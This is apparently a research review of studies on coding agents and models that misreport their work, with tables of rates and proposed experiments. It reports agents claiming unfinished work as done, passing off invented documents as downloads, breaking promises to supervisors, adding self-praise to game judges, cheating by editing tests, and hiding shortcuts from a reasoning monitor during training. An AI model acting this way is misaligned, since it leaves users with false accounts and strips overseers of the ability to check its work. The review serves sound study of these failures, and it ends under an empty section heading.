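Developers' complaints are easier to collect at scale than agents' reports that someone has checked. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. They found 16,118 such episodes, 22.58% of which involved inaccurate self-reporting. Typically, the agent had said that something was finished or working when it was not.

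That percentage is a share of episodes, not sessions. It comes to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of sessions contained one that the search found. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37% of reports while checking only one report per session.

Their broader definition explains part of the difference. Another part is that Tang and colleagues couldn't count a false report if the developer never noticed it or quietly fixed the problem. The two studies also overlap. More than a quarter of the sessions in Tang and colleagues' data come from SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues found their 339 challenged claims by starting from episodes Tang and colleagues had labelled.

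Between February 2025 and April 2026, inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the episodes, but the number of episodes per user message fell. False reports may not have become more common, because other problems may have declined faster. The rise in share isn't statistically significant when code editors and command-line programs are analyzed separately. Command-line sessions became more common over the period, which may explain some of the overall rise, since self-reporting problems make up 26.66% of episodes in those sessions, compared with 20.36% in editors.

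Agents rarely corrected these problems unprompted. Among episodes of all kinds where the log shows a resolution, agents corrected themselves unprompted in 2.99%, while 91.49% required the developer to object. These figures probably make agents look somewhat worse than they are, because the search targeted objections.

Complaints are also a poor guide to how often a problem occurs. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,623 descriptions of agent failures from Reddit posts, and 10.3% of them were about agents reporting actions they hadn't taken. But when 73 experienced users read descriptions of 23 kinds of failure, the share who had experienced each kind was unrelated to how often it came up on Reddit. These users rated the failures that were hardest to notice as the most serious. They considered false reports of actions both serious and hard to notice,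 so these failures are probably especially likely to happen without anyone complaining.

### Tasks that cannot succeed

Another way to study misreporting is to make sure that every agent has a failure to report. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, wrote 200 tasks that an agent couldn't complete as asked, because a tool was broken or a document was missing, for example. They tested eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier. For a goal $g$, let $\Phi$ be 1 if the evidence indicates success and 0 if it indicates failure. An agent engages in what Guo and colleagues call upward deception when

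$$\Phi(R_f, g) > \Phi(\tau, g),$$

where $R_f$ is the final report and $\tau$ is the record. In other words, the report indicates success and the record indicates failure. Despite the name, this definition doesn't require any intention to deceive. The table shows how often agents failed to mention the problem.

| What went wrong | Average over the models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
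| The tool for reading the file was broken | 62.5% | 27.5% and 97.5% |
| The file did not contain the answer | 76.4% | 55.0% and 90.0% |
| The file was unreadable, and the agent used a similar one instead | 53.6% | 2.5% and 90.0% |
| There was no tool for downloading the document | 72.1% | 30.0% and 97.5% |
| The document did not exist | 60.7% | 0.0% and 82.5% |

When the document did not exist, agents wrote one themselves and passed it off as the download in 45.0% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-5 often wrote a substitute too, but it always labelled it as synthetic, which Guo and colleagues counted as honest. On the other four kinds of task, which involved broken tools, GPT-5 left the problem unmentioned in 42.5–75.0% of runs.

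Some failures went unreported partly because of the instructions. Many of the tasks with a broken tool or an unhelpful file required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left the agent no room to explain that it couldn't read the file. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models, the rate of unreported failure fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one, from 87.5% to 52.5% for another and from 95.0% to 72.5% for the third. Even without the required format, these agents left about half or more of the failures unreported.

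Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but the same three models still concealed 25–50% of failures. For the conference version of their paper, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a separate tool for reporting failure. Unreported failures fell from 92.5% to 25.0% when the reading tool was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing. So the lack of a suitable place to report failure explains much of the unreported failure in the first case but very little in the second.

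### What developers report about their own models

According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic measures false claims of completion in its system cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the model as the company's most aligned so far on an automated audit of behaviour. Anthropic also reports a "surprising number of cases" in which the model answered confidently although it was unsure. Opus 5 makes up facts slightly more often than the previous version, Opus 4.8, even though it is more accurate overall. Stating a doubtful fact confidently is different from misreporting one's own work, but both leave the reader more certain than the evidence allows.

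OverclaimBench found that Opus 5 misled readers in 59.0% of incomplete reviews. The card reports that when Anthropic monitored its own use of the model, fewer than 0.01% of outputs contained attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately. The two results are compatible because Anthropic's much lower figure covers breaking restrictions, not false reports, and because a single long task can involve a great many outputs.

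### Why the rates differ so much

OverclaimBench alone can yield four quite different rates from the same 1,140 runs:

| What counts as misleading | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| False claims only | 35.9% | 52.8% |
| False claims and silence | 54.6% | 80.4% |

Guo and colleagues' results are best compared with the 80.4% figure, because they also count silence about a failure as misreporting, and every run contained a failure that the agent should have reported. Their rates are somewhat lower, even though the study used older models and deliberately obstructed the tasks. Obstruction may make a failure harder to overlook, since a broken tool returns an error message, whereas nothing alerts an agent to a file it never opened. But the tasks, models and judges all differ, so the comparison can't show whether agents have become more or less honest.

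Yang and colleagues' 37.24% is very close to the 35.9% of OverclaimBench runs with a false claim, but this is mostly coincidence. Smyth and colleagues checked only for false statements about which files the agent had read, on tasks they had made tedious. Yang and colleagues checked every claim they could about ordinary programming and included claims that merely went beyond the evidence. If Yang and colleagues had counted only false statements about files read, their rate would surely have been much lower.

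None of these studies varied how the models were trained, so we can't tell from them why agents misreport. The overall rate of misleading reports depends on both how often an agent falls short and how often it hides this when it does. Opus 5 left 61% of its OverclaimBench reviews incomplete and misled the reader in 59% of those, or 36% of all its runs. If it fell short on only 5% of easier tasks and hid this at the same rate, about 3% of its reports would be misleading. A developer might then think the model was much more honest, although it would be no more likely to admit a failure.

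## Does training cause the misreporting?

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) that training probably does cause the misreporting. He had used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult projects, often letting agents run unattended for long periods. The agents stopped early and said they had finished, played down problems, and sometimes cheated without making this clear. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks, on work outside ordinary programming, and where a program couldn't easily check the result.

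Greenblatt calls this apparent-success-seeking, a tendency to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He suspects that the agents picked up a jumble of habits that scored well in training, because the judges of hard-to-check tasks couldn't distinguish success from the appearance of it. For example, agents tended to skip the parts they were most likely to get wrong, and Greenblatt guesses that training rewarded them for skipping these parts and not reporting it. He doesn't think the agents have a coherent hidden goal.

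In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for something. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the agent described the old code as kept for "backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

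Agents usually answered this kind of direct question honestly, so they probably had access to the information when they wrote their reports. That makes ignorance a less likely explanation. But the question also hints at the answer and may lead an agent to check something for the first time. An agent that tends to agree with its user might admit to a gap that doesn't exist. Asking the same question after complete runs would show how often agents make such false admissions.

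AI reviewers were less reliable. Some write-ups convinced them that an agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when they had been told to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs in which the agent cheated could look better while accomplishing less. If the judges used in training are as easy to convince, they have a high false positive rate on this sort of work. But Greenblatt could observe only his own reviewers, not the judges Anthropic used.

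The fact that agents misreport mostly on hard tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because they also have more failures to hide there. If Greenblatt's explanation is right, agents should hide a larger share of their failures when the work is harder to check, even if it is no harder to do. He does not make this comparison.

He acknowledges that the essay is based mostly on his own experience with two models, and that his way of using them probably brings out the problem. Other users have told him that overselling is less of a problem with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He is unsure how much of the behaviour would remain if developers perfected the incentives in training.

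Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that the behaviour will greatly diminish within a year, or at least stop being one of the main obstacles to using the agents, and a 45% chance that it will virtually disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks that stretch future agents as much as his tasks stretched these two. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on work so hard to check that experts often disagree about it. Five months later, Smyth and colleagues found newer Claude models overclaiming, but they didn't test Opus 4.5 or 4.6 on the same reviews, so their results can't show whether the behaviour had diminished.

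### Changing a model's beliefs about its judge

A more direct test is to change what a model believes its judge rewards and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using checkpoints (saved copies) from a capabilities-focused RL run, without safety training, for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the judge rewards.

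A reward-seeking model is normally hard to tell from one that does what its developer wants, because the judge rewards what the developer wants. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues used a language model to write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, in which the judge and the developer favor different behavior. In one set, OpenAI's automatic judge rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, these preferences are swapped. They then trained one copy of each checkpoint on each set.

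The documents describe what the judge and the leadership want but never show an AI model acting on it, so there is no behaviour to imitate. Højmark and colleagues used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the prompt or suspect a test. The documents had to describe both parties because, in early trials that covered only one, models inferred that the other wanted the same thing.

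Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often a model shows behaviour $f$ when it has learned that the judge wants $f$ and the developer wants the opposite. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The result is positive if the model sides with the judge, negative if it sides with the developer, and zero if the documents make no difference.

In the main honesty test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, in about 300 runs per entry.

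| Checkpoint | Judge rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Judge rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned anything from the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. By default, it behaved much as it did when it believed the judge cared only about completion. It mostly stopped breaking its promise when it believed the judge cared about honesty. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, perhaps because they mention honesty so often.

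In a second test, which is closer to misreporting, the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies figures in a regulatory report. Again, beliefs about the judge made little difference to the early checkpoint's behavior and a large difference to the late one's.

Højmark and colleagues tested whether later checkpoints might just be better at remembering and applying the documents. They used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the judge against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Over four checkpoints, the models increasingly favoured the judge's style. The results changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other. A general improvement in using the documents should have affected those conflicts too.

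The late checkpoint did mention the documents more often in its reasoning. The trend towards the judge persisted when the researchers counted only runs where the model recalled the preferences correctly, although very few early runs qualified. They ran these checks only on coding style, so better recall could still explain part of the 78-point difference in promise-breaking.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks where the models could cheat by editing the tests. In one of the style tests, the average shift towards the judge's preference was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. They compared the trained models with the originals, not with copies trained on the same tasks with protected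 tests, so ordinary RL may account for some of the increase.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and they don't measure overclaims. A reward-seeking agent that expected its judge to read the whole record would have a reason to report accurately. The experiment supports only one step in Greenblatt's argument, that RL can make a model's honesty depend more on what it predicts will earn reward.

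The o3 checkpoints lacked the training in honesty and other rules that developers usually add. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a model keeps following such rules when later training rewards breaking them. They trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a written constitution, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, it gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests of this kind, compared with 82% for a model without the constitution. By 120 steps, the two models gave harmful answers at about the same rate.

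The constitution did change the models' reasoning. The models with a constitution preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the model without one. This resembles the excuses Greenblatt saw, such as agents citing time limits that didn't exist. But Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful answers, not false reports, and lying on a separate honesty test barely rose in the models with a constitution. A reward can override a rule it directly opposes without making the model less honest in general.

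### Self-praise that raised the score

In two other projects, developers noticed models adding favourable comments to their output during training, and traced this to the judge. For *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained an assistant with a reward model that scores answers against written principles. In early experiments, the assistant often praised its own answers at the end of them.

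Sun and colleagues measured the effect on the reward model using pairs of answers that people had already ranked. The reward model agreed with the human choice 72.1% of the time. When they added a passage of self-praise that began "This response perfectly engages with the instruction", agreement fell to 17.3%, so the praise reversed most of the reward model's correct choices. They presumably added it to the answer that people had rejected, since agreement fell well below the 50% expected from random choices.

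The remedy was to give the reward model another principle, that the assistant should not comment on its own answers. Agreement rose to 89.8% on the altered pairs and was 69.8% on the ordinary ones. It was probably higher on the altered pairs because the praise now identified the worse answer. The principle works against this trick, but an assistant could still find a subtler way to recommend itself.

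The second project, the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), trained a language model to simulate computer environments by predicting what a real terminal, website or phone would display after an agent's command. Another language model, the judge, compared each prediction with the real output and scored it on five qualities, including factual accuracy. The simulator learned to insert assurances, such as a claim that an operation had "completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Its scores rose, but its predictions did not become more accurate.

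The team added a program to check some predictions for correctness and had the judge assess predictable content by exact match, so praise there earned no reward. They also had the training software extract the prediction from the rest of the model's text, so the judge did not see any self-praise in the reasoning.

A simulator has no work of its own to report, so its assurances weren't overclaims in the usual sense. But an agent trained inside it could still have received reports that failed actions had succeeded. In both projects, the training reward favoured claims of success whether or not the output was good, which is the mechanism Greenblatt proposes.

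Other judges may be much harder to influence. In SALMON, a reward model that used no written principles still agreed with people on 56.3% of the altered pairs. Yang and colleagues also cite tests in which a fixed persuasive text, with no information about the task, won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4. But that text replaced the answer, whereas SALMON's assistant praised an answer it had given. A judge that rejects empty praise might still give too much credit to praise attached to plausible work.

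### Could something else explain it?

An agent may be wrong about what it has done. Some of the agents Yang and colleagues studied may have sincerely expected their fixes to work. Honest error is a poorer explanation for false claims about which files an agent has opened, because the agent's own record shows which ones it opened. Honest error should also lead some agents to report less than they did. Smyth and colleagues couldn't detect such underreporting, because they gave the same label to every run that touched all the files, whatever its report said.

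*Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) describes a simulation that could help answer this question. An agent has to match fictional orders with delivery records and submit a report. It sees a score equal to the share of orders in its report that it has marked complete, so it can raise the score by leaving out difficult orders or marking unfinished ones complete. A separate program replays its actions to distinguish ordinary failure from unsupported claims of completion. Researchers could run the same agents with a score that ignores these marks. If false marks became rarer, honest error could not be the whole explanation. If they didn't, the agents might be making honest errors, or they might have a habit from earlier training that no longer depends on the score.

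Lost context is a related possibility. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and on long tasks the software may replace earlier material with a summary. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 often finished just before it reached its limit. Opus 4.6, whose limit is five times as large, left tasks badly incomplete much less often, but it still tended to stop early at 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, well short of its one-million-token limit. In OverclaimBench, all the files fitted within each model's limit, which counts against lost context, although a model can overlook text that is still available to it. The decisive test would be to give agents an accurate list of the files they had opened, just before they write their reports. If they had merely lost track, the false claims should largely disappear.

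Agents may also learn to stop early if training limits length, for example by penalising long outputs or cutting off long runs. Greenblatt thinks this is probably part of the problem, and he found that agents given a budget used it as an excuse to finish. This would still be an effect of training, but not of rewarding convincing accounts. Length limits explain unfinished work better than false reports, since admitting that work is unfinished takes only a sentence.

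Researchers could test whether false reports come from a length penalty or from a judge who is easy to convince by training four copies of a model. Two would be trained with the penalty and two without, and in each pair one judge would see only the report while the other would also see the full record. If the penalty causes false reports, it should make them more common under both judges. If the cause is a judge who is easy to convince, false reports should increase mainly when the judge sees only the report.

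Some false reports may begin with a subagent. Greenblatt saw agents get important facts wrong, apparently because another agent's write-up had misled them. But in OverclaimBench, most reports on incomplete reviews were misleading even when subagents were banned. Smyth and colleagues also note that Opus 5 doesn't seem to use subagents unless asked, and it often falsely claimed a full review in the main test, where nobody asked it to use them. Researchers could keep the subagents' work the same and replace their summaries with accurate ones that list the unread files. If the main agent misreports because it trusts false summaries, it should then tell the user about those files. Researchers would still have to explain why the subagents' own summaries were wrong.

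Finally, agents may be copying people. Language models first learn to write from human text, and people also announce that a job is done without listing what they skipped. Wen and colleagues' question-answering model was already inventing evidence before RL, so reward can't have been the only source of that habit. Imitation is a less convincing explanation for SALMON's assistant, since people rarely end an answer by calling it perfect. It also doesn't readily explain why o3's checkpoints became more sensitive to the judge during RL. In Naboulsi's comparison, made-up citations were far more common after further training. That is evidence against the original human text as their source, but further training can also include imitating example answers.

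The cleanest test of whether imitation or reward causes the misreporting would start with two copies of a model that has learned only by imitation. Both would be trained with rewards on the same long tasks, with the same judge and length limits. The judge would reward one copy's reports without seeing the record, and would check the other copy's reports against it. If imitation were responsible, both copies should overclaim about as often as they did at the start. A rise only in the copy whose judge saw no record would be strong evidence that the reward caused it.

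## What happens when the steps are graded as well as the result?

A pupil can reduce 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The answer is right, but the same trick turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. A teacher who sees only the answer has to give full marks, but one who also sees the work can take marks off for the crossing-out. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this fraction to illustrate a mistake that AI models also make.

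Developers have the same choice as the teacher. With outcome-based feedback, they reward a model for its final result, however it got there. With process-based feedback, they judge each step, including the final answer. Process-based feedback looks like an obvious remedy for a judge who is too easily convinced by a result, and it has mostly helped in mathematics.

### Right answers with wrong steps

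Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared the two approaches in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. In the outcome-based version, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote many solutions to each problem and then trained on those that ended in the right number. In the process-based version, the same model learned to imitate worked solutions that people had written.

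They also trained reward models to pick the best of 96 solutions. An outcome reward model learned to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. A process reward model learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. Without a reward model, they chose the most common answer.

The table gives two error rates for each combination. The second covers only problems with a correct final answer, and people checked 200 of those per model.

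| How the model learned | How it chose a solution | Wrong final answer | Right answer, but a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

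The models in the first two rows differ little in final-answer accuracy. But out of 100 problems, the model trained on final answers would give about 15 right answers with a faulty step, compared with about 9 for the other model. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It reached the right answer, 12, after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

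The step error rates are rough estimates. Two people checked each solution, and the 19.8% would be 7.9% if both had to agree that a step was wrong and 31.7% if one was enough. Besides getting different feedback, one model practised on its own solutions while the other learned to imitate people's. When Uesato and colleagues gave the imitating model further training on final answers, its step error rate rose only slightly, from 11.4% to 12.1%. So rewarding final answers may have failed to teach good habits, rather than damaged existing ones.

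The outcome reward model judged steps better than its training would suggest. Its verdicts matched people's marks on the steps 85% of the time, but matched only 77% of the final-answer labels used to train it. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. By contrast, an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction might earn more reward by manipulating its users.

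### Choosing the solution with no weak step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers mostly chose wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly, because these revealed its errors.

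The resulting process reward model gives each step a probability $q_t$ of being correct. The score of a whole solution with $T$ steps is the probability that every step is correct:

$$S = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t.$$

When the step scores are multiplied together, ten steps at 0.99 each give a score of 0.90. If one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.27, so nine good steps can't make up for a bad one.

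When this process reward model chose among many solutions to each of 500 competition-style problems, 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model got 72.9% right, the outcome reward model got 63.8%, and taking the most common answer got 61.3%.

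That comparison was unfair because the two reward models had trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, which the large process reward model graded in place of people, and the ones trained on step grades still did better. Lightman and colleagues think the Uesato study found no such advantage in final answers because its step labels, fewer than 10,000, were too few. In the experiment with smaller models, a small amount of process feedback also did about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback.

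However, the model that wrote the solutions never trained on the reward model's scores, so it had no chance to learn which wrong steps score well. The experiment therefore shows that step grades are good for choosing between solutions, but not how reliable they remain when used as a training reward.

### Turning step grades into a reward

Using step grades in training requires a rule for adding them up, and each rule has its own loopholes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, gives one in which each step earns

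$$r_t = \log q_t.$$

The sum of these rewards is the logarithm of Lightman and colleagues' score. Each $q_t$ is at most 1, so an extra step cannot raise the total, and a model has some reason to leave steps out. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) instead uses the proportion of steps that are correct, judged against a worked solution. If a developer computes that proportion over the model's own steps, a solution with four correct steps out of five scores 0.8, and adding five trivial but correct steps raises it to 0.9.

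The same work also combines the two kinds of feedback. Let $P$ be the proportion of correct steps and let $A$ be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With weights that add up to 1, the reward is

$$R = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)A.$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a right answer with half its steps wrong earns 0.75, a wrong answer with nine of ten steps right earns 0.45, and a fully sound solution earns 1. The right answer with flawed steps no longer gets full marks, but it still earns more than the wrong answer until $\lambda$ passes about 0.71.

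When only the final answer is graded, every step in a solution gets the same reward or penalty, whether or not that step is correct. In the solutions that *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined, 18.2% of the steps leading to right answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps leading to wrong answers were correct. Splitting a marking guide into separate rewards for each step produced better results than other RL methods on six reasoning benchmarks, and more often produced sound reasoning.

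One theoretical argument holds that step grades shouldn't be necessary. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the training data cover enough of the possible solutions, learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from steps by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. That factor can still be large for a long task. The theorem also concerns how much data a model needs to learn what is rewarded. Learning this efficiently doesn't help if crossing out sixes is rewarded as much as dividing properly.

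On harder problems, models often reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues found six forms of this in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on final answers. For example, it would check a formula for one number and conclude that it held for all, or assume without proof that a triangle was equilateral. To discourage this, the researchers trained a reward model to grade whole solutions against a marking guide written for each problem.

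They then measured the share of problems on a US competition for which a model found at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts. It was 26.7% with rewards for final answers and 62.6% with rewards based on the marking guides. The share of problems with a right answer but no sound solution fell from 31.2% to 21.3%, so unsound successes were still common.

Stronger models made the same kind of mistake, at least in 2025. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 29 of them correctly, 4 with unsound reasoning, and the smaller o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 with unsound reasoning. The questions were chosen to be troublesome, so the rates on ordinary mathematics were presumably lower.

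### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Google got much worse results with another kind of text, the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning reward without properly doing the task. The run wasn't part of any model that Google released.

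Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives three measurements from it:

| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Shortcut-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without any mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning had apparently fallen by well over half, but the solutions showed more signs of shortcuts than before. A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

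The 61% is a fall in how often certain words appeared, which isn't quite the same as a fall in how many shortcuts the model admitted to. Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the rise in suspicious features. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned 89 and left 11 unmentioned. At the end there would be 126, with 80 mentioned and 46 unmentioned. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while the number mentioned at least once would have fallen by only about a tenth. The model may mostly have learned to talk about its shortcuts less often and less plainly.

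There is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, rather than the model dropping the subject as it got better at the task. In a comparable Google run, the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever applied the penalty, and the mentions stayed roughly constant. However, this is a comparison of two small runs. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), which quotes these results, also points out that Gemini models have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. Other developers' models might therefore change their wording less readily.

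Google cites this run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer has few other ways to find out about a shortcut that isn't obvious from the solution, and penalising the model for mentioning it removes that information but leaves the shortcut in place. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* had already found that light training against a monitor of the reasoning improved behaviour, but that under enough pressure models learned to hide their intentions.

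Leaving the reasoning ungraded doesn't guarantee that it is candid, however. At the start of Google's run, 11.2% of shortcuts went unmentioned. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that training can favour self-serving reasoning even when nobody grades it. Suppose breaking a rule earns an extra reward of 1, and a monitor catches one violation in ten and imposes a penalty of 5. Breaking the rule then gains 0.5 on average. Methods such as GRPO make the whole text of a high-scoring attempt more likely, including any argument the model made beforehand to justify the violation.

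Khursheed and colleagues' models argued that their rules didn't apply and then gave harmful answers, much as Baum would predict. Baum's argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how strong the effect is. It does mean that a developer who avoids penalizing the reasoning still has to catch the shortcuts.

### Why a proof is different

Grading the written steps made mathematics more reliable, but in Google's run it made the reasoning less informative. The simplest explanation is that the text served a different purpose in each case.

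In a proof, the steps are what the user asked for. A model that leaves out a false step to avoid a penalty still loses marks for the gap, so the easiest way to satisfy a competent grader is often to find a valid step. In Google's run, by contrast, the shortcut was in the solution and the reasoning only mentioned it. The model could avoid the penalty by dropping the mention, which is much easier than solving the task properly and doesn't put the reward for the shortcut at risk.

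Of these examples, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has taken the grading of proofs furthest. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that models rewarded for correct final answers often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted invalid proofs as correct. They therefore trained a verifier to imitate experts, who gave a proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. They then trained a second model to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. A smaller part of that model's reward was for assessing its own proof accurately.

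When allowed to write and revise many proofs per problem, the finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American university competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded those proofs, so the result doesn't depend on the verifier's grading. The model needed a lot of computing to reach this score, starting with 64 proofs per problem and checking each one 64 times.

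The verifier had to list a proof's faults and then score the proof, but at first its reward depended only on the score. It could therefore earn full reward by correctly guessing that a proof deserved 0 and inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues added another model to check whether the listed faults existed and justified the score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the model that measured this rise also supplied the new reward.

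A list of faults in a proof is a report on that proof, so a rule against ever grading reports would have forbidden this remedy. It could work because the checker had the proof and could look for each fault in it. The penalty in Google's run evidently didn't depend on whether the reasoning matched the solution. If it had, it would have applied to hiding a shortcut but not to honestly mentioning one.

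Even for a proof, the grader must be able to tell a valid step from one that only looks valid. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Grading every step gives a weak judge more chances to err, and gives the model more chances during training to learn which errors the judge makes.

### Answers the model already knew

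One failure that Mang and colleagues found, the "miracle step", is hard to place on either side of this distinction. The model goes through confused or invalid working, then suddenly writes down the right answer. In their example, it has to find two functions that satisfy an equation. It tries two pairs that fail, then gives the correct pair with no working that leads to it.

To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other kinds of unsound solution. Lucky guessing is unlikely to explain this, because many were competition problems with a wide range of possible answers. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised many of the answers from its original training text.

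If so, the model didn't get the answer from the steps it wrote, which were closer to a clumsy cover story. Grading solutions against the marking guides reduced miracle steps by 71%. Either the model had learned to derive answers it used to recall, or it still recalled them and had learned to write better derivations.

For someone who wants a proof, it hardly matters how the model found the answer, because a valid derivation is valid either way. Mathematicians often guess a result before they can prove it. This reader benefits from the rise in problems with a sound solution. But someone who wants to know whether the model can solve unfamiliar problems has lost a useful warning sign. A leap to the answer used to suggest that the model had memorised it, and training has removed most of those leaps whether or not it has stopped the memorising.

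So the same text can be the work itself for one reader and a report of the work for another, and grading it can help the first reader while misleading the second. Researchers could find out what the marking guides had changed by altering the numbers in familiar problems so that the memorised answers became wrong. A model that had learned to derive its answers should solve most of the altered problems, while one that had only learned to present them better should often reach the old answer through neat, plausible steps.

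## Can a model be trained to explain its answers so that a weaker judge can check them?

If a grader is too weak to tell a sound step from one that only looks sound, a developer can look for a better grader or train the model to write solutions that a weak grader can check. But a model rewarded for convincing a weak grader may also learn to convince it of wrong answers.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) made that danger part of the training. In its game, a powerful network called the prover tries to make a weaker one, the verifier, answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, whether or not that is correct. The verifier earns reward only for correct answers.

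In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a picture contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the plus sign's coordinates, and the verifier learned to look there. If there was no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the patch that most resembled one, and the verifier rejected it. Verifiers trained only with cooperative provers were easy to deceive, presumably because they had never needed to check anything.

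### Why the verifier should commit first

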